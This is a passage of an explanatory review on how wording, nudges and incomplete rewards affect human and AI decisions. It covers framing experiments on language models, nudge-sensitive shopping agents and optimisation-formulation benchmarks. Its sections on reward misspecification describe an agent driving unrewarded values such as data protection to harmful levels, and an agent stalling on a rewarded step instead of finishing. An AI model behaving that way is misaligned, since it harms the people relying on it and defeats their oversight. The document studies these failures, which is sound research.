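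Sher and McKenzie's experiments suggest that speakers do choose words in this way, and that they tend to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected. In one experiment, described in their later chapter *Framing effects and rationality*, people rolled a six-sided die six times and reported the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted some of the dice so that the less common colour came up often. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of people described the result by the number of black rolls if black was the rarer colour on the die, but only 36% did if it was the more common one.

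Listeners respond to this pattern. In another experiment, each person sat in front of a full cup of water and an empty cup, poured half the water into the empty one, and was then asked to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the edge of the table. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. Participants' answers to a questionnaire showed that they had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

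None of this proves that inferences cause framing effects, but Leong and colleagues tested whether they do in a 2017 study that McKenzie and colleagues summarise. One group read that a basketball player either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and rated the player more highly after reading "made". A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Each person in a third group read that the player made 40% and missed 60%, together with one estimate from the second group. They rated the player more highly if their estimate came from someone who had read "made", so the inference was enough to produce the effect without any difference in how the player was described.

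The disease problem is harder to explain this way. Sher and McKenzie gave people full information about both programmes and asked them to describe each one to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. This is some evidence that a speaker's wording reveals their preference. But in the original problem, both programmes are described in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths, and researchers have not established that this favours one programme over the other. The lung cancer experiment has the same difficulty, because it described surgery and radiation in matching terms.

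### What a test has to control

A person or machine whose answer changes in a test for framing effects may be responding to the wording itself, something the wording implies, or missing information. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* notes that the disease problem only partly describes its certain option. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, while the description of the gamble covers both possibilities. Anton Kühberger found in 1995 that the framing effect vanished when the certain option mentioned all 600 people.

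A tester also needs to stop the wording from serving as a clue. Assigning descriptions at random isn't enough, because the listener doesn't know they were assigned that way. Language models learn from text whose writers chose their words for reasons, so a model could also have learned to treat wording as a clue. The tester can supply the fact that the listener might otherwise infer, such as the survival rate of the usual treatment. The tester can also say that a coin toss determined the wording, but that may not be enough. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people, in which giving the speaker less freedom to choose the wording reduced the framing effect only sometimes, whereas making the speaker and listener competitors reduced it consistently.

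A listener may also draw an inference and reject it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, had people read a report stating either that girls do as well as boys at maths or that boys do as well as girls. The first wording implies that boys set the standard. Among people who did not cite these sentences as an influence, 77% judged boys naturally better after the first wording and 35% after the second. Among those who cited them, the figures were 51% and 29%. In a second experiment, with groups that had no stereotype attached, citing the sentences made no such difference. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the listener missed the implication. A model trained to avoid stereotypes might pass a test about girls and boys and still respond to the same wording on other subjects.

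Leong's method would suit AI agents well, because a tester can start as many fresh copies of a model as needed. One copy reads a slanted description and estimates the background facts. Another reads a neutral description with that estimate attached. If the second copy's choices shift as much as those of a copy that read only the slanted description, inference about the background facts could explain the whole effect of the slant.

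Even when an agent can soundly infer something from a user's wording, the inference should change its decision only if it moves the probability past the point where the two acts tie. Suppose a user tells the storage agent either that deleting the backups "saves $8,000" or that keeping them "wastes $8,000". Suppose also that users say "wastes" half the time if nobody will need the data and a quarter of the time if somebody will. Deleting the backups and moving them are equally good when the chance that the company will need the data is 0.3%. If the agent starts with a chance of 0.4%, "wastes" lowers it to 0.2% and "saves" raises it to 0.6%, so the agent should delete the backups after "wastes" and move them after "saves". But if it starts at 2%, "wastes" lowers the chance only to about 1%, and the agent should move the backups after either word.

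## Whether equivalent wording changes what AI models choose

A storage agent may have a good reason to respond to a user's choice of words, but researchers have also tested whether AI models respond to wording when they have no such reason. Many of these tests are based on the disease problem. In Tversky and Kahneman's original, support for the certain option was 50 percentage points lower when the description mentioned deaths instead of lives saved. In similar tests, AI models have shown gaps of about 2 to 79 points. The size of the gap depends on the model, whether it can calculate an answer, and whether it works through the problem before replying.

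### A problem that models have read about

The disease problem is so famous that a model's training text almost certainly describes it and its result. A model that gives the usual human answers may therefore be reproducing those descriptions. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this possibility on gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

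Some of Bose's prompts named the framing study the model was taking part in, and others presented the same choice as a routine task. Some used the textbook outbreak problem, and others used an invented problem with the same structure. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose the certain option when the prompt described gains rather than losses.

| Scenario | Study not named | Study named |
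|---|---|---|
| Textbook outbreak | 2 | 62 |
| Invented problem | 2 | 79 |

When the prompt didn't name the study, the model chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings. A rate that close to 100% could have hidden a framing effect. Bose also ran a version with an added sentence that described the model as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others. With this sentence and the study still unnamed, the model chose the certain option in about half of all choices, but the gap between the two wordings on the textbook outbreak was still only 4 points. When the prompt did name the study, the same sentence reversed the effect, and the model chose the certain option less often under gain wording than under loss wording.

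Naming the study mattered more for the invented problem than for the textbook outbreak, but the reverse should have happened if the model had simply remembered the textbook result. Bose suggests that the model may have learned in general what a framing study is supposed to find. These results come from one model and one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 is weak evidence, though the difference between 2 and 62 is much stronger. A researcher who mentions framing in the prompt could measure an effect as large as the one in humans, even in a model that hardly shows one in ordinary use.

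### When arithmetic settles the choice

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) wrote new gambles to reduce the risk that models would recognise a famous problem. They gave three pairs of these gambles to 20 models and 360 people.

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
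| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared as losses, so the second choice became one between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. Ge and colleagues also swapped the order of the options, varied whether the model had to explain its choice, and sometimes replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past results. This made 324 questions, and they asked every model each one ten times.

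The models fell into two groups. Leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose almost as if they were maximising the average payoff. Their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always does so, and were nearly the same whichever option came first. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reply without working through the problem at length, and their correlations were below 0.5. Their choices changed a good deal with the order of the options, the switch from gains to losses and the request for an explanation.

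Training in mathematics seems to account for much of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. Ge and colleagues compared two versions of the same open models. Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model after ordinary training to follow instructions, but like a reasoning model after training in mathematics. Asking for mathematics in the prompt did not have the same effect. Most conversational models moved closer to the best average payoff when they had to add one sentence of explanation, but often moved away again when the explanation had to be mathematical.

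The result for order is good evidence about redescription, because swapping two options changes nothing else. The result for gains and losses is weaker evidence, because winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, and an agent may treat them differently without any framing effect. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it picks A among the gains as often as it picks B among the losses. A cautious person might take 3,500 for certain over the gamble, and also accept a certain loss of 3,500 to avoid the risk of losing 5,000. This person's preferences are stable, but they get the worst possible score on that pair. An agent that maximises the average payoff gets the best score, because turning every gain into a loss reverses which option has the higher average. The reasoning models' high scores therefore show mainly that they calculated the average payoffs.

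People also scored higher for consistency than conversational models, but the score compares percentages for the whole group. A group that splits evenly both times counts as perfectly consistent, no matter how many members changed their answers.

When given past results instead of probabilities, every leading model moved away from the best average payoff, and conversational models moved much further than reasoning ones. Some movement is reasonable, because a short list of results gives less information than a stated probability. For example, a prize with a 10% chance has a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 results. Many models came closer to the best average payoff with 100 results than with 20.

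### When the options tie

In the disease problem, one option saves 200 people for certain and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Both save 200 on average, so the average gives no reason to prefer either. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested models on four similar problems, in which an outbreak threatens 600 people, a crisis threatens a $600,000 fund, a storm threatens 600 pieces of equipment and a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest. The safe option always keeps a third. The gamble has a one-in-three chance of keeping everything in two of the problems, and a chance between 10% and 50% in the other two. They presented each problem in both gain and loss wording.

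Chandramouli and Gernand required the six models to answer with a single letter, and switched off the thinking step in Gemini 2.5 Flash so that all of them would reply directly. Every model chose the safe option less often under loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points, the same direction of change seen in people.

They then tested whether a model that read more about the options would depend less on the wording. Each problem came with seven cards on topics such as cost, timing, reliability and the worst case, and the model could choose up to two, three or four to read before answering. The table shows the gap between gain and loss wording in percentage points.

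| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Seventeen of the 18 gaps with cards are smaller than the same model's gap without cards. But Chandramouli and Gernand could be reasonably confident that the gap was below 10 points in only two cases, GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two.

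Even this improvement may overstate how much information reduces a model's sensitivity to wording. Most details on the cards count against the gamble. With cards, the models chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so the gap could shrink only if they also chose it more often under loss wording. A card that gives a good reason to avoid the gamble would produce that change even in a model that was as sensitive to wording as before. The cards also mention both what an option keeps and what it loses, so a model that reads them sees both descriptions. Models with cards chose what to read before answering, while models without cards answered in one step, and the extra step may itself have affected their choices.

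Much of the gap that remained for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one prompt, which described the outbreak as "400 people will die for certain". With cards available, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 73% of the time on that prompt and GPT-4o 66%, but both chose it at least 96% of the time on every other prompt. The models may have recognised the disease problem, or they may have reacted to the word "die", which the other prompts did not need. The gap without cards also changed when Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the problems while keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. It differed between versions by 7 points for the most consistent model and 50 points for the least consistent.

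A group of 198 students also answered the original problems. When they read at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. When they read more, there was no clear difference. But the students chose how many cards to read and always saw the gain problems first, so the comparison cannot show that reading more made them less sensitive to the wording.

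When a problem's options are tied, a model loses nothing on average by changing its answer with the wording. It has no settled preference between the options, and something has to break the tie. But a tie need not produce a large framing effect. When Bose's prompt did not name the study, gpt-oss-120B hardly changed its answer to the textbook outbreak problem between wordings. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, so their results cannot show how much reasoning would have narrowed each gap.

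### Asking a model for advice

Most people who consult a model ask about practical decisions, such as whether to accept a treatment, make an investment or take a company to court, rather than about a pair of gambles. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 situations like these, each with four different chances of success, from 20% to 80%. One version of a prompt might mention an "80% chance of success", another a "20% chance of not succeeding", and a third was neutral. This made 2,880 prompts, which the models had to answer with yes, no or uncertain.

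Changing the wording from gain to loss changed the answer in 32.4% of the matched sets.

| Answer to gain wording | Answer to loss wording | Matched sets |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 |
| No, or uncertain | One step closer to yes | 129 |
| Yes or no | The opposite | 42 |
| Any | The same | 4,491 |

Only 0.63% of the sets flipped between yes and no. Nearly all the other changes were a single step, and over 90% of all changes were towards caution under loss wording.

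Chance explains little of this. Zhang and colleagues put 32 of the situations to three of the models again, in more conversational language, and asked each question three times. Answers disagreed in 7% of comparisons when the wording was the same and in 34% when it was different. Three people compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them, and they also judged that the answers to loss wording presented the action as riskier.

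Reasoning models also changed their answers, GPT-5 in 33.4% of sets and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 22.8%, Qwen3-VL-235B in 21.6%, and GPT-4o-mini, the least consistent, in 63.3%. The Gemini 2.5 Pro result is particularly informative because that model was also one of those that followed the arithmetic closely in Ge and colleagues' gambles.

The difference arises because a gamble comes with its probabilities and payoffs, while a question about a treatment with a 60% chance of success leaves out how good success would be, how bad failure would be, and how confident an adviser should be before recommending it. The model only has to multiply to evaluate the gamble, but it has to fill in the missing details about the treatment itself, and the wording can affect how it does so. A user who mentions failure may also be worried about it, so some of the model's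 added caution could be a reasonable response to that worry.

A modest shift in a model's scores can also explain why many answers change but few reverse completely. As a made-up example, suppose a model scores each action from 0 to 100, answers "yes" above 60, "no" below 40 and "uncertain" in between, and that loss wording lowers every score by 8. An action that scored 65 drops to 57, so the answer changes from "yes" to "uncertain". One that scored 45 drops to 37, so the answer changes from "uncertain" to "no". An answer would change from "yes" to "no" only if the wording lowered the score by more than 20.

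A forced choice between two options has one cut-off instead of two, and a tied problem falls exactly on it. The same modest shift could produce a very large gap there, like those Chandramouli and Gernand found, but it would produce none in a gamble where the model calculates that one option is better and always takes it. The 79-point gap on tied problems and the 32.4% of advice that changed therefore can't be compared directly, and neither figure is an estimate of how often wording changes a model's decisions in general.

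How much a changed answer matters depends on what the agent does with it. If a storage agent asked a model whether to delete some backups, it would probably keep the data whether the answer was "uncertain" or "no". But a change from "yes" to "uncertain" could lead the agent to ask somebody first instead of deleting the data. That change occurred in about 10% of Zhang and colleagues' sets.

None of these experiments included the strongest models available in late 2026. The newest were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini changed its advice in 23.4% of sets. More capable models may not be steadier, since GPT-5 changed its advice more often than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which did so in 29.2% of sets.

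### Defaults, suggestions and order

An agent that uses software also encounters defaults, recommendations and ordered lists. Behavioural scientists call such a feature a nudge if it steers a choice without removing any of the options. Cherep et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, adapted a game from an earlier study of nudges in people. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes. The player knows what each kind of prize is worth but has to spend points to find out how many of each a basket contains.

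*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) compares the 14 models with people in a game where players choose between baskets. When one basket was the default, people chose it about 88% of the time, and several models chose it 99% to 100% of the time. When the game suggested a random basket at the start, people took it 35% of the time, and many models took it much more often. When the suggestion came after the player had already chosen, some models followed it only 7% to 13% of the time, compared with 25% for people.

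These changes alter more than the wording. The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, which is a good sign when the prizes have similar values. In an earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), GPT-4o Mini scored 143 points without a default, less than the 150 that random choices would earn, and 180 with one. People improved from 161 to 175. In that case, the models accepted the default more often than people did but scored no worse.

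Suggestions are a better test, because the game picked the suggested basket at random and revealed only its largest number. In the same earlier version, without a suggestion, GPT-4o did as well as people, at 171 points. With an early suggestion, people earned 172 points and no model earned more than 159. An agent should give some weight to the revealed number, but GPT-4o gave it too much, or gave too little to the numbers it could still have uncovered.

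The same applies to highlighting, which made one kind of prize cheaper to inspect. The lower price is a reason to look unless the prize is worth very little. Dolan reports that people followed highlights on these low-value prizes 57% of the time, and most of the models did so 83% to 100% of the time.

More reasoning sometimes helped. According to Cherep et al., some recent reasoning models came close to people's sensitivity in some configurations, but this took substantial computing. Asking other models to think step by step did not reliably make them steadier. Dolan reports the researchers' estimate that running agents robustly could cost 30 to 100 times as much as running standard models.

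Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, moved from this artificial game to a realistic shopping website. An agent saw two similar products in separate browser tabs and put the one it judged better in its basket. Across more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, they changed which product the agent saw first and added labels to some products, such as "This product is a best seller!" The table shows results for six of the models when both products had the same price and customer rating. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the chance of choosing a product.

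| Model | Effect of seeing the product first | Effect of an added label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +93 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | −40 | +62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −47 | +56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −24 | +56 |
| GPT-5 | −5 | +53 |
| o3 | −4 | +48 |

The order of the two tabs is the cleaner test because it gives no information about the products. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought whichever product it saw first. Most of the other models tended to choose the second, while GPT-5 and o3 showed only small, statistically insignificant effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the models most affected, although order had barely affected its choices in Ge and colleagues' gambles.

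For many of these agents, order seems to work as a tie-breaker. When the products differed in price and rating, the effect of order on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 2 points. A single shopper loses little if an agent breaks a near-tie by position, but if thousands of shoppers use the same agent, the seller whose product is in the favoured position could win most of the near-ties. Order still had a large effect on two models when prices and ratings differed. Seeing a product first raised GPT-4.1 Nano's chance of choosing it by 89 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 35.

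The labels are harder to judge because several of them give the agent a reason to buy. The most effective one said the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. The next, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", changed what the shopper would receive. An agent that has found no other difference between two products has good reason to choose the one that comes with a free second item. The labels also had less influence when the agent had other differences to consider. Their effect on GPT-5 fell from 53 points to 13 when the products differed in price and rating.

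Thirty people chose among the same differing products, and a label raised their chance of choosing a product by about 10 percentage points. The increase was 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31 for GPT-4o, but only 8 for o3 and less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so agents are not always more suggestible than people. The researchers did not test people on the products with matching prices and ratings, where labels affected the agents most.

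The agents had no information about what the shopper wanted. When the prompt added that the shopper did not trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. When it said that the shopper valued expert recommendations highly, the agents followed them nearly every time and paid little attention to price or ratings. Some of the agents' apparent suggestibility may therefore come from guessing at an unstated preference, although the guesses varied widely between models.

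### The same problem in a different story

A longer description can change a model's choice far more than a label does. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reanalysed an experiment by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari in which models played the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The experiment presented the game either as a business meeting between chief executives or as a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. The payoffs were the same in both stories, and each model played each one 300 times.

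| Model | Cooperated as a business partner | Cooperated as a friend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 91% |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues had to estimate the numbers from published charts, but an error in reading a chart could not account for a change from 0% to 99%. These models are several generations old, so current models may not behave the same way.

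Changing the story may also change the outcomes themselves. In a single prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so beliefs about the other player's choice cannot justify cooperating, but caring about the other player can. If GPT-4 gave weight to a friend's payoff and none to a business rival's, the two stories had different outcomes for it even though the numbers were the same. A table of each player's own points fully describes the outcomes only for a player who cares about nothing else. Whether an AI agent should respond to the story in this way depends on whose interests it is supposed to serve. An agent negotiating for a company, for example, should not give away the company's money because the other side's message was friendly.

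Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to change how dilemmas were framed without changing the facts. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains more than 24,000 dilemmas about moral choices, medical triage, legal judgments and conflicts between a person's roles. They first recorded which option a model preferred, then rewrote the dilemma to push the model towards the other option. Some versions emphasised a different value, such as free expression instead of people's safety. Others described the model's original choice in long-term terms and the alternative in immediate terms, or described the alternative more vividly.

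On average, 28.6% of decisions flipped. Hwang and colleagues also tried plain paraphrases to find out how many decisions would have flipped after any change of wording. The table gives the range across three small open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Kind of rewriting | Decisions that flipped | Flips after a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on a different value | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
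| Emphasis on the short or long term | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| More vivid description | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

Vivid descriptions changed the models' choices no more than paraphrases did. The other two kinds of rewording had a larger effect, but they probably did not always preserve the facts. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader of the second version does not learn that the post is harmful, and could reasonably be less willing to remove it. Similarly, saying that a consequence will arrive this week rather than in a few months changes the facts, unless the original already made the timing clear.

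Hwang and colleagues report that the same pattern held for larger models and for proprietary ones. In the three small models, an average of about 28% of decisions flipped across all the rewritten versions. The average was about 18% for plain paraphrases, which were not meant to push the model in any direction.

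## What AI agents leave out when they build the problem themselves

A user can find out whether an agent's answer depends on wording by asking the same question in several ways. Suppose each rewording independently has a 30% chance of making the storage agent choose the wrong act. Taking the majority of nine answers would cut its error rate to about 10%. But if the agent leaves out every state in which someone needs the backups, it will give the same wrong answer all nine times.

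Considering more options can also make an omission more damaging. Suppose the storage agent has 100 ways to cut the bill and ranks them by how much they save. The top options will tend to give up something whose value the bill doesn't show, such as backups, spare capacity or security logs. An agent that looks at only three options may never come across them.

### Rewarding only part of what people value

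*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an incomplete goal is bound to do harm. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person rewards a machine for only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to increase its reward.

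They first proved that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could increase its reward by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

That need not be a bad result, because the lowest level may be tolerable and the gains may be worth more than the losses. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up worse off than any level you care to name:

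- Any change that goes far enough in one direction becomes either impossible or bad for the person. Endless gains in one attribute therefore can't make up for endless losses in another.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

If the first condition fails, some incomplete reward exists that the machine can pursue without pushing the person's welfare permanently below every level.

In an invented example, a company cares about two attributes, its savings, x, and how well it protects its data, y. x + y can't exceed 10. Each unit of either is worth 2 to the company up to a level of 5, and 1 beyond that. A negative y means active harm, such as leaking the data. The company starts with x = 2 and y = 8, and rewards its agent only for savings.

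| Savings (x) | Protection (y) | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 17 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 17 |
| 10 | 0 | 15 |
| 20 | −10 | 5 |
| 105 | −95 | −80 |

The agent does good work at first, and a company that checked early would be pleased. After x reaches 5, each further unit of savings adds 1 in value but removes protection worth 2.

Both conditions matter. If something outside the agent's control kept protection from falling below 3, the agent would stop at x = 7, where the value is 18, and the company would be better off than when it started. If every unit of either attribute were always worth 1, the total would stay at 10 however far the agent went.

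Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, so their total is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the designer rewards only the sum of revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, value rose, levelled off and then fell. It eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they rewarded.

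### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes a fixed reward and a machine that never stops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways to relax these assumptions. In the first, the machine must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so any increase in its reward is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard to do when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

In the second, the person keeps changing the reward. In the example above, the company would reward savings until x reached 5 and then switch to something else or turn the agent off. The person is sure to gain if they always reward the attributes that are currently worth most per unit of resources, the agent doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the agent could waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded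 one, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

A reward can also be wrong without leaving out a whole attribute. For example, it may respond to every attribute, but in a simpler way than people do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that such rewards deserve study too, and finds conditions under which they can also lead to catastrophe.

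One example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People rate the four possible settings of the switches, and the agent agrees with their ratings of three.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

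Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and an agent could agree with people about 99.9999% of them and still prefer a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a test can exclude all such agents only if it rules out every disagreement. The proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce such an agent.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another fault, where the agent is rewarded for reaching the real goal but also gets a small reward for a step towards it. If reaching the goal sends the agent back to a long stretch with no reward, it can get more reward on average by staying at the step. For instance, a storage agent that scored points for each day it spent investigating the backups might never finish.

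An incomplete measure is not always harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether stronger optimisation reduces what people care about depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. In the two-attribute example, the same reward for savings is good at x = 2 and bad at x = 6.

### Misjudging what a person could have done

Developers can avoid writing a reward by having the agent infer people's goals from their choices, but the agent then needs to know what else those people could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a robot watching someone shop for peanuts. The shop has a cheap packet with dull packaging and an expensive one with flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude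 that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

The robot in their experiments assumes that people usually choose well, but not always:

P(choice c, given a goal) = exp(β × reward of c) ÷ sum over all options of exp(β × reward of the option)

A larger β means the person chooses the best option more reliably. If the robot has the wrong list of options, the sum on the right is wrong, and so are the robot's inferences.

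Suppose the storage agent sees that an administrator has kept old backups on fast, expensive storage for years. The agent starts out thinking that the company is equally likely to value fast access or to care only about cost. If the administrator could have used cheap storage, the formula might give a 90% chance of this behaviour under the first goal and 10% under the second. The agent would then be 90% sure that the company values fast access. But if the administrator knew of no other storage, they would have done the same under either goal, so the agent should still think each goal 50% likely.

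Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through four small grid worlds that contained lava. They sorted the mistakes a robot could make about people's options into five classes and measured how much reward it lost in each, compared with a robot that knew the real options. The average loss was close to zero in three classes, 0.23 in a fourth, and 2.06 in the fifth, where the largest loss was 24.7.

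In the harmful class of errors, the robot both wrongly assumed that the person could have taken the best route and overlooked some of the routes they could take. A person who picked the least bad of several poor routes might then appear to have picked the worst route on the robot's list. In one such case, the robot inferred that the person wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of the options people might have had, since this makes the worst class of mistake less likely. But this would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot mistakenly included an option the shopper hadn't noticed. The experiments also used toy worlds and mostly random lists, so the averages are weak evidence of how often real agents make each kind of mistake.

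### Turning business requests into optimisation problems

Operations research turns business problems, such as scheduling a factory, into mathematics that a computer can solve. It is a good place to study how agents build problems because experts do the same job and clients judge the results. In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 31 tasks from paid consulting projects worth $3.68 million in total. Each agent received the client's original brief and data, with identifying details removed, and could question a simulated client who knew the business but offered no mathematical advice. Hidden checks then tested whether the agent's solution obeyed the client's rules and compared its quality with that of an expert's solution the real client had accepted.

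Eleven models each attempted every task five times. Solutions that broke a rule scored zero. Other solutions were scored on quality, with the expert's solution set at 100. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Solutions that obeyed every rule | Quality of those solutions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 100.6 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.6% | 100.4 | 82.9 |
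| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4% | 100.0 | 77.4 |
| Hy3 | 45.2% | 96.9 | 43.8 |

When the agents' solutions were valid, they were about as good as the expert's. Grok 4.6 fell 13.4 points short overall, and about 86% of that came from solutions that broke a rule. The scoring somewhat exaggerates how much broken rules matter, because a solution that barely breaks one rule, and that a client might be able to repair, gets the same zero as a useless one.

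Wang, Liu and colleagues also traced individual errors to their source. For nine of the eleven models, the most common kind of error was in how the agent set up the problem, rather than in the code or the delivery. Fixed constraints accounted for 43% of Claude Opus 5's errors, while objectives and the handling of uncertainty accounted for 69% of Grok 4.6's. These are percentages of the number of errors, not of the score lost, so they don't establish which kind of formulation error lowers the score most.

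Leaving one term out of the objective can lead to bad plans in a group of tasks about moving shared bikes between stations. The agent plans four hours at a time, so the objective has to include a penalty for stations that are short of bikes when the four hours end. Without that penalty, a plan that empties a station just before the end scores as well as one that leaves bikes for the next customers.

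The comparison with the expert's own methods is less flattering to the idea that an agent should simply optimise what the client asked for.

| Feature of the final solution | Agents' average | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the client's objective with a substitute | 26.4% | 38.7% |
| Used a general-purpose solver | 78.0% | 93.5% |
| Chose to split the problem into parts | 23.2% | 41.9% |
| Used valid limits to narrow the search | 27.3% | 45.2% |

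The expert used substitute objectives more often than the agents did, usually to guide a solver through a hard problem in stages. A substitute does little harm if its designer knows what it leaves out and the finished solution still has to satisfy the client.

Depending on the model, agents asked 87% to 98% of their questions before writing any code to solve the problem, which was too early to learn from their own mistakes. Later questions seemed more useful. At most 37% of any model's early questions led to a confirmed fix, compared with about 71% of the questions Hy4 Preview asked while checking a complete solution. Agents probably ask late questions only when they have found a specific problem, which would make a fix more likely regardless of timing. Still, a failed attempt can reveal a gap in the brief that nobody would have noticed by reading it.

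Other systems formulate a problem in steps. *A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025) uses separate copies of a language model to extract the parameters, goal, choices and constraints from a description, and then to build states, actions and rewards from them. *SolverLLM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searches through many formulations and keeps those that score well. The score depends on whether a solver finds a valid solution and whether a language model rates that solution as suited to the formulation. If the formulation leaves out one of the client's constraints, a solution can suit the formulation and still be useless to the client.

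### Options that nobody listed

A user who asks whether to delete the backups or keep them has left out the option of moving them. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such omissions matter by adding two options to each of 307 two-option moral dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something important from both sides. The other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in somebody the dilemma had ignored. Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma.

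Both people and models often abandoned the original options. Graduate students and graduates had written the new options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 had written them for the other 143.

| Who chose | Chose a new option written by a person | Chose a new option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| 15 models, on average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

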